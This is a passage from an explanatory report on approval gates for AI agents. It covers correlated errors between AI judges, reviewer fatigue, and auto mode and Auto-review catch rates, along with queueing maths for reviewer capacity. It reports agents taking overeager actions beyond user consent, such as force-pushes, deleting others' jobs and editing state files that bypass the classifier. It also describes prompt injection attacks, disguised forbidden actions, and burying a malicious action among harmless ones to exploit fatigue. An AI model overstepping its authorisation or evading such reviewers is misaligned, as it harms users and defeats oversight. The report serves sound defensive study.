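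Similarity can also make a reviewer too generous towards the author. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine AI judges to mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to the judge by how far the two agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

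A score of 0 means two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

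Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing a more capable reviewer may therefore lower *m* but raise *r*.

Adding more models and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A gate can let any one reviewer block an action, so that a lone dissenter counts. But each extra reviewer then adds another chance of a wrong denial, which *RTLReviewBench* calls the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

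*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and xAI could find faults planted in a set of agent instructions. Each model missed different faults, but together the three found them all. The test used one small public example, and planted faults may be easier to recognise than a subtle fraud. Models seem most likely to fail together on questions with an attractive wrong answer, and a competent fraudster tries to supply one.

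None of these studies measured whether two AI reviewers approve the same dangerous actions, so an organisation can't get its value of *r* from them. Until it measures its own, it should treat a second model as a modest improvement and look for a different kind of reviewer, such as a person or a set of fixed rules. Jing observes that rules can miss an action whose meaning a language model would recognise, but that persuasive wording that sways a model does not affect rules. Jing did not test rules and a model together.

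### When two people check

People's errors may correlate less than those of language models, but people can check less carefully when they share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. In a laboratory simulation, Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who knew someone else was monitoring the same automated process checked it less than people who worked alone, and the pairs did not detect more failures.

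The same thing can happen when the partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects, alone or after a robot had checked them. The robot was generally reliable but overlooked five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. A person who sees requests only after an AI reviewer has passed them is in a similar position.

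Loafing raises *m* for each reviewer, so the pair misses more even if their misses are unrelated. Suppose each misses 20% when working alone, and knowing about a colleague raises this to 35%. The pair then misses 12%, the same as two fully attentive reviewers whose misses correlate at 0.5.

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% noticed with a single check and 33% with a double check. When the vial was wrong, 54% noticed with a single check and 100% with a double check. Both results favour a second check, though the trial was small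 enough that chance could explain the difference in detecting the wrong dose.

A much larger study of real wards found less benefit. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and for these the study found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. The likely reason is that only 36 of them (1%) were double-checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose the other was about to confirm. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

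When policy let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were about 29% lower for the doses they chose to double-check. The study was observational, so the nurses who chose to check may simply have been more careful. Still, it suggests that a second check can be worthwhile when the checker has a reason to do it beyond compliance.

A review gate can enforce the separation that the hospital's nurses mostly skipped by hiding the first reviewer's decision and comments until the second has recorded their own. It can also have each reviewer enter a fact they looked up themselves, such as the last four digits of the supplier's account from the original contract. Telling reviewers that auditors will compare their individual results may reduce loafing, because a joint decision would no longer hide each person's work.

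Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires separate checks by two people in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An AI reviewer can't be one of the two. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

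The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the safeguard in some of the settings where a false match does most harm, since a person might be arrested or turned away at a border because of it. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The requirement does not cover an agent's payments or deletions, but separate verification would suit any gate that requires two approvals.

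### Tying an approval to one action

An independent reviewer protects against harm only if the action that runs is the one they saw. Jing's gate ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run. When it makes its decision, it calculates the file's hash, a short string that changes if a single byte changes. The gate and the executor both recalculate the hash before the file runs, and a mismatch blocks it. The executor itself records each approval it uses, so that none can be used twice. If a separate component kept this record, a failure there could make an old approval reusable.

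GitHub applies a similar principle to code. If someone adds new commits after Copilot has approved a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would dismiss a person's. For the €48,000 payment, the hash would have to cover the amount, the account number and the invoice number.

Jing tested the system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. The attack success rates below cover the 117 disguised actions that could run.

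| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate with simple text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, with structured requests and an audit log | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate plus a hash check just before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| All of these plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The hash check made no difference to the disguised actions, because they don't depend on swapping a file after approval. But with the check, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering cases, up from 61.3%. The drop from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the operating system's sandbox, so the approval process did not provide all of the system's protection.

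The sandbox also caused the wrong denials, which affected 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not, so it approved tasks that the sandbox then refused. Using the same list of folders for both should prevent many of these denials. With so few tasks, the true rate of wrong denials could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

Jing, an independent researcher working alone, ran all the tests on one Windows computer. The 7.7% also comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing reran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted.

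The benchmark had no independent reviewer. Whenever the gate asked for human approval, Jing assumed that the agent would approve its own request and counted the action as allowed. A good reviewer would probably have stopped some of the remaining attacks, but Jing did not test this and warns that people can be persuaded too.

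## How many dangerous actions reviewers catch

How much safety an approval step adds depends on how often the reviewer catches dangerous actions. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission so often that researchers can study many decisions. People who routinely answer these requests can miss most of the dangerous ones. AI reviewers catch far more when the danger is obvious, but they can also miss most harmful actions when it is unclear what the user has authorised.

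### Anthropic's test of people and auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks each action) answers permission requests in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

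The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention as requests accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

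Anthropic also reports how often the two reviewers disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, auto mode and people caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the expected figure would have been 1 − (910/1,053 × 116/1,053), or 90.5%, so the misses were only weakly correlated. Adding a person raised auto mode's catch rate by just 0.6 percentage points, mainly because people caught so few commands. People also did worse on the commands that auto mode allowed, refusing 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people as well.

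The study has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than an engineer protecting a live database. The study also doesn't report the rate of wrong denials in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that refused every action would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

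### Evidence from real sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. OpenAI's automated reviewer has a similar approval rate, but a high rate alone doesn't prove that either is careless. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do push back when a question seems worth their attention, although rejecting a plan may only mean that they want a different approach.

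Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

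These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and there is reason to expect the two groups to differ. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which could produce such a gap even if the two modes were equally safe. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the pipeline flagged a different share of sessions in each mode.

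People can do much better than 13.6%. In a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants who had to approve actions as they came up refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions by an agent, or about 60%. That analysis was exploratory. The experiment also used seven overreaching actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers got one dangerous command among many routine prompts, and a rare danger is probably easier to overlook.

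The approval prompt may also lack information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Even experts take shortcuts when overseeing AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect" oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

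### OpenAI's catch rates

OpenAI has published catch rates, which it calls recall, for Auto-review, its automated reviewer for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted, for instance by weakening a security setting.

Auto-review also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. That figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the actions Auto-review allowed were not serious enough to block.

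OpenAI used synthetic cases for these tests because its staff's work contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since people and AI systems attacking it found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Auto-review performed less well in an outside test. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each against several coding agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when it ran in Auto-review mode. Auto-review therefore reduced successful attacks by about 69%, well short of 99.3%. However, the 69% and 99.3% figures measure somewhat different things, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

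None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without a reviewer, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves. Because almost nothing dangerous reached the reviewer, this test can't measure the reviewer's catch rate.

### The price of catching more

A reviewer can always catch more by denying more, so designers also look at precision, the share of its denials that are correct. Auto mode works in two stages to manage this tradeoff. In the first, a fast filter flags anything suspicious. In the second, the same model reconsiders only the flagged actions, this time reasoning through each one before it decides. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real overeager actions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees:

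| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

If an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, the filter alone would catch 93 of the dangerous ones and wrongly block about 8,500 safe ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. Adding the second stage would therefore let through ten more dangerous actions but wrongly block about 8,100 fewer safe ones. Even then, about five out of six blocked actions would be safe. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

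OpenAI made a similar choice for the AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a modestly lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to raise a finding only if its expected value is positive:

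P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct finding saves $200, checking any finding costs $20 and a false alarm does another $30 of damage, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 22% sure. If a correct finding would prevent a $50,000 loss, that threshold falls to 0.1%. Favouring precision therefore makes sense for comments on everyday code, but much less so for a review step that holds large payments.

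Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priority when they train a model to write code. They want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and accept that the checks may be oversensitive. An organisation that takes a checker from one setting and uses it in the other could get too many false alarms or too many misses.

### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results for auto mode than Anthropic did. Its test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling stale jobs. The requests are deliberately ambiguous about what the agent may touch. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similarly named jobs belong to other people. Fixed rules determine the permitted targets, and an action counts as unsafe if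 it affects anything else.

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

This is partly because many actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project folder, because a user can normally review them through version control. In AmPermBench, however, that folder contained files recording the state of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files directly. Of the 93 such edits, 51 were unsafe, and a better classifier wouldn't have stopped any of them.

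The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it, or 70%. Anthropic's study used commands that were clearly dangerous, but many of the commands in AmPermBench look ordinary and are harmful only because the target belongs to somebody else. The classifier often can't check who owns the target because Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool output, which removes information about ownership. Anthropic does this so that neither the agent nor a hidden instruction can lead the classifier to approve an action it should block.

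Anthropic's analysis of auto mode's misses is consistent with this. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because theirs was a stress test and Anthropic's figure came from accidents in ordinary work. They tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, using one model and four kinds of simulated task. Anthropic has described later improvements. After it gave the classifier more information about the environment, the share of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%.

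AmPermBench also doesn't compare the classifier with humans. The user who asked for the cleanup may know which jobs are theirs and, if so, could catch mistakes that the classifier can't.

Put side by side, the figures vary as much with the test as with the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Clearly dangerous commands, one per session | 13.6% | Anthropic |
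| People | Overreaching actions | 60% | *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* |
| Auto mode | The same clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 83% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks | 19% | Ji and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | Trębacz and colleagues |

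### How holding more actions can let more danger through

If reviewers tire, a gate that holds everything may be less safe than one that holds less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, of which Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An automated guard scores each action's risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of *C* requests and then becomes less reliable with each further one. After *n* requests, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

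max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to hold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to hold | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the gate holds everything |
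|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions run without review when a gate holds too few actions, but holding too many tires the reviewer with safe requests, which leads them to approve dangerous ones later.

Turan simulated the reviewer rather than testing people, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A real gate should probably hold a far smaller share of actions than 64% or 72%, because two-thirds of Turan's 125 actions were dangerous, whereas most of what a working agent proposes is harmless. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

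In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the gate held 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it held 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

Any catch rate also depends on who decides which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. AI personas are a poor substitute for people, so 0.52 is only a rough indication of how much human reviewers would agree. Still, a reviewer who allows an action that someone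 else considers dangerous may be applying a different standard rather than being careless.

### Whether automated review should replace human approval

Anthropic acted on its findings by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

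The case for the change is that an AI reviewer checks the 500th request as carefully as the first and often replaces something much weaker than careful review. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts harm security, because frustrated users approve commands they don't understand or turn the prompts off. An automated denial is also less disruptive, because the agent gets a reason and can often find a safer route. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

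Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package that instructs the agent to run a second package that steals data, because running the second package would look like a normal part of running the tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

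Despite its headline figures, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that people oversee agents badly, but they blame the way companies build and deploy the agents. Users have to do their own work while judging actions that arrive faster than they can read them. Because the agent does most of the work, users get less practice and become worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because it leaves operators poorly prepared for the moments when they most need to step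 in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could make the next version of an agent harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, those reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, without evidence that it has happened.

The paper's proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers breaks and regular practice at the underlying work. Some of these would slow work down, and the paper notes early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

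They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is already under way. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

The position paper doesn't show that its proposed remedies would raise the catch rate, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's study doesn't show what a rested reviewer with good information would catch. The central disagreement is whether 13.6% reflects a limit of human attention or a badly designed prompt. The 60% refusal rate in the randomised experiment suggests that the design and frequency of requests matter a good deal, but no study has compared auto mode with a well-supported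 reviewer on the same actions.

An organisation can also have a person review the actions that an AI reviewer approves. Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000, for an expected loss of $500. If the AI reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions, the expected loss falls to $55. A person who catches 5% of what is left, as Anthropic's testers did, saves less than $3, while five minutes of their time costs $5. A person who catches 60% saves $33, although that rate may be optimistic for actions that have already got past an AI reviewer. If the possible loss is $50,000, even the better reviewer saves $3.30, which is less than their time costs. Adding a person is therefore worthwhile mainly for high-stakes actions, and only if the person gets few enough requests to read each one properly.

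## Matching review capacity to the volume of requests

Whether reviewers can read each request properly depends on how many arrive and how long each one takes. Turan contrasts a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. If each takes five minutes to review, five take 25 minutes and five hundred take almost 42 hours, a full day's work for more than five people.

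If a company's agents produce ten requests an hour and its only reviewer takes five minutes per request, the average request would take half an hour to get a decision, even though the reviewer can handle twelve an hour. A small rise in volume would stretch that to hours.

### Why queues form before reviewers are fully busy

If a request arrived exactly every six minutes and every review took five, no request would wait. But real requests come in clusters. When three arrive together, the third waits ten minutes, and when none arrives for twenty minutes, the reviewer is idle. The reviewer can't save that idle time for the next cluster, so a queue forms even though they have enough time overall.

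The simplest formula for the delay covers a single reviewer. If λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, then

average time from request to decision = 1/(μ − λ).

With λ = 10 and μ = 12, the average request takes half an hour, including 25 minutes of waiting and five of review. Requests wait this long even though utilisation (λ/μ) is 83%, which leaves the reviewer idle for an average of ten minutes an hour.

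Under Little's law, the average number of open requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request stays open, so here it is 10 × 0.5, or five. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, so it can be used to estimate the delay at a real gate without timing individual requests. If a gate receives ten requests an hour and has 30 open on average, each request stays open for about three hours on average.

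| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows any spread of review times:

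average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is utilisation, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The wait doesn't include the review itself. If review times follow an exponential distribution, v is 1 and the wait is the same 25 minutes. If every review took exactly five minutes, v would be 0 and the wait would halve to 12.5 minutes. If nine reviews in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 32, the average would still be five minutes, but the wait would rise to 53. An organisation that records only the average review time can badly underestimate how long requests wait.

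Agents may also submit requests in bursts, for example when one finishes a plan and proposes a dozen changes at once. The formula then gives a figure that is too low, and it fails altogether in a sudden surge like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. In the single-reviewer model, the time to a decision is itself exponentially distributed, which follows from a result in *Coding for Fast Content Download* (2012), a paper about fetching data from several servers. With an average of 30 minutes, about 14% of requests, or 11 of the company's 80 a day, take more than an hour.

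*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, points out that whoever writes the gate's rules needs to know how many reviewers there are, because the rules determine how many requests arrive. In the running example, a stricter rule that adds one request an hour doubles the average time to a decision.

*SARC* also proposes comparing the average wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. Its worked example gives a person ten minutes to decide on purchase orders of €50,000 or more. The share of requests decided in time is a better test than the average wait. With two reviewers, the running example's queue would have an average wait of only one minute, but about 19% of requests would still be undecided after ten minutes, mostly because some reviews are long. With one reviewer, 72% would be undecided.

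### Sharing a queue or requiring two approvals

Adding a second reviewer can make the queue much shorter, or lengthen it, depending on what the organisation asks them to do. The table gives the average time to a decision under four rules, assuming each reviewer handles twelve requests an hour.

| Rule | At 10 requests an hour | At 11.5 an hour | Most they can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 12 an hour |
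| Two reviewers, each assigned half the requests | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 an hour |
| Two reviewers sharing one queue, either can decide | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 24 an hour |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 42 minutes | 2 hours 46 minutes | 12 an hour |

When reviewers share a queue, nobody sits idle while a colleague has requests waiting. For *n* reviewers, *SARC* gives the average wait as

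P(wait)/(*n*μ − λ),

where P(wait) is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. For two reviewers and ten requests an hour it is 24.5%. The average wait is about one minute, and the review adds five.

If both must approve, each request goes to both reviewers, and the gate waits for the slower one. Mathematicians call this a fork-join queue. *Coding for Fast Content Download* notes that an exact formula for the average time is known only for two servers. That formula is

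average time = (12 − ρ)/8 × 1/(μ − λ),

where the 12 is part of the formula and has nothing to do with the reviewers' speed. With ρ = 10/12, the average is 42 minutes. As a check, *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010) gives a simple upper bound, which for two servers is one and a half times the single-server figure, or 45 minutes.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers work in parallel and that their times are unrelated. If the same requests are slow for both, the true figure would be somewhat below 42 minutes. If the second reviewer starts only after the first has finished, the average rises to about an hour.

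Requiring both approvals thus doubles the reviewer time without increasing the number of requests the gate can handle. Whether it raises the catch rate depends on how independent the reviewers are. The rule makes more sense for a minority of actions. If ten requests arrive an hour and one needs both approvals, the two reviewers have eleven reviews to do and time for 24.

A gate could also send each request to both reviewers and accept the first answer. By the formula in *Coding for Fast Content Download*, this takes only about four minutes, because the first reviewer to finish frees the other. The method suits identical copies of a file much better than human judgement, because the first answer may come from a reviewer who didn't open the invoice.

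### How long recovery from an absence takes

Suppose the company's only reviewer leaves for two hours. The agents keep submitting ten requests an hour, so 20 new requests are waiting when the reviewer returns, besides any that were already open. The reviewer handles twelve an hour while ten more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only two an hour. Clearing the 20 new requests takes ten hours, which is longer than a working day.

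In general,

recovery time = length of absence × λ/(μ − λ).

If requests arrived at six an hour, the reviewer would clear the backlog from the same absence in two hours, but at 11.5 an hour it would take 46 hours. Requests that arrive after the reviewer returns also wait behind the backlog. In the running example, the absence delays about 120 requests by an average of an hour, although only 20 arrived while the reviewer was away.

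A second reviewer makes recovery much faster. If a colleague joins when the first reviewer returns, the two clear 14 more requests an hour than arrive, and the backlog is gone in under an hour and a half. No comparable backlog forms if the colleague covers during the absence, which is why it helps to name a fallback reviewer in advance.

These figures assume that the agents stop when the reviewer goes home, but many agents keep working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. If the agents in the running example worked around the clock, they would submit 240 requests a day to a reviewer who can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift. The queue would never clear, even if the reviewer was never absent.

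### What one company did when reviewers fell behind

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

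| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code in total, but not enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests. The shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

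Before the surge, one in ten of the company's pull requests that got a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. This 90th-percentile time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more skipped human review. A manager who tracked only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the delays had been resolved.

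This is plausibly what happens when an organisation runs short of reviewers and doesn't want work to stop. It lets more work through with less human review, partly by policy (the company introduced automatic approval late in the period) and partly through reviewers' habits. Bartolucci and Vivo offer an explanation that doesn't rely on laziness or fatigue. Time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so each review causes more total delay as the queue grows.

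Under the earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile, a greater review burden means that an item must be more likely to contain an error before it is worth checking. In one of their illustrative calculations, this threshold rises from 11% to 33% as risky items become more common. Reviewers then skip more doubtful items just when there are more of them. In the running example, a reviewer who cuts each review from five minutes to four reduces the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to 12. Response-time targets therefore encourage reviewers to rush unless the organisation also measures what they miss.

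Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also not significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix once the researchers accounted for developers' overall activity.

That is some evidence that automated review can replace part of human review for ordinary code. It is weaker evidence about safety, because reverts happen only when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Code is also easier to reverse than most of the actions a review gate should hold, so a flat revert rate is little evidence that automated review would be safe for payments or deletions.

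The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it had many new repositories and no limit on its AI budget. In repositories created before 2022, the gains in output were small and statistically uncertain. The study had no comparable company that kept its human review, so it can't show what the lost review would have caught.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Under the conditions for independence set out earlier, that developer is the author. Counting them as a reviewer instead would change whether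 independent review appears more or less common for agent-written code than for human-written code.

### Slowing the agents and limiting unreviewed work

The simplest way to shorten a review queue is to slow the flow of requests. When reviewers are working close to capacity, a small cut in requests can greatly reduce delays. For example, reducing the flow from 11.5 to 10 requests an hour, a 13% cut, reduces the average time to a decision by 75%. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for reviewers. When requests exceed it, the organisation slows its agents, pauses the low-priority ones or adds reviewers.

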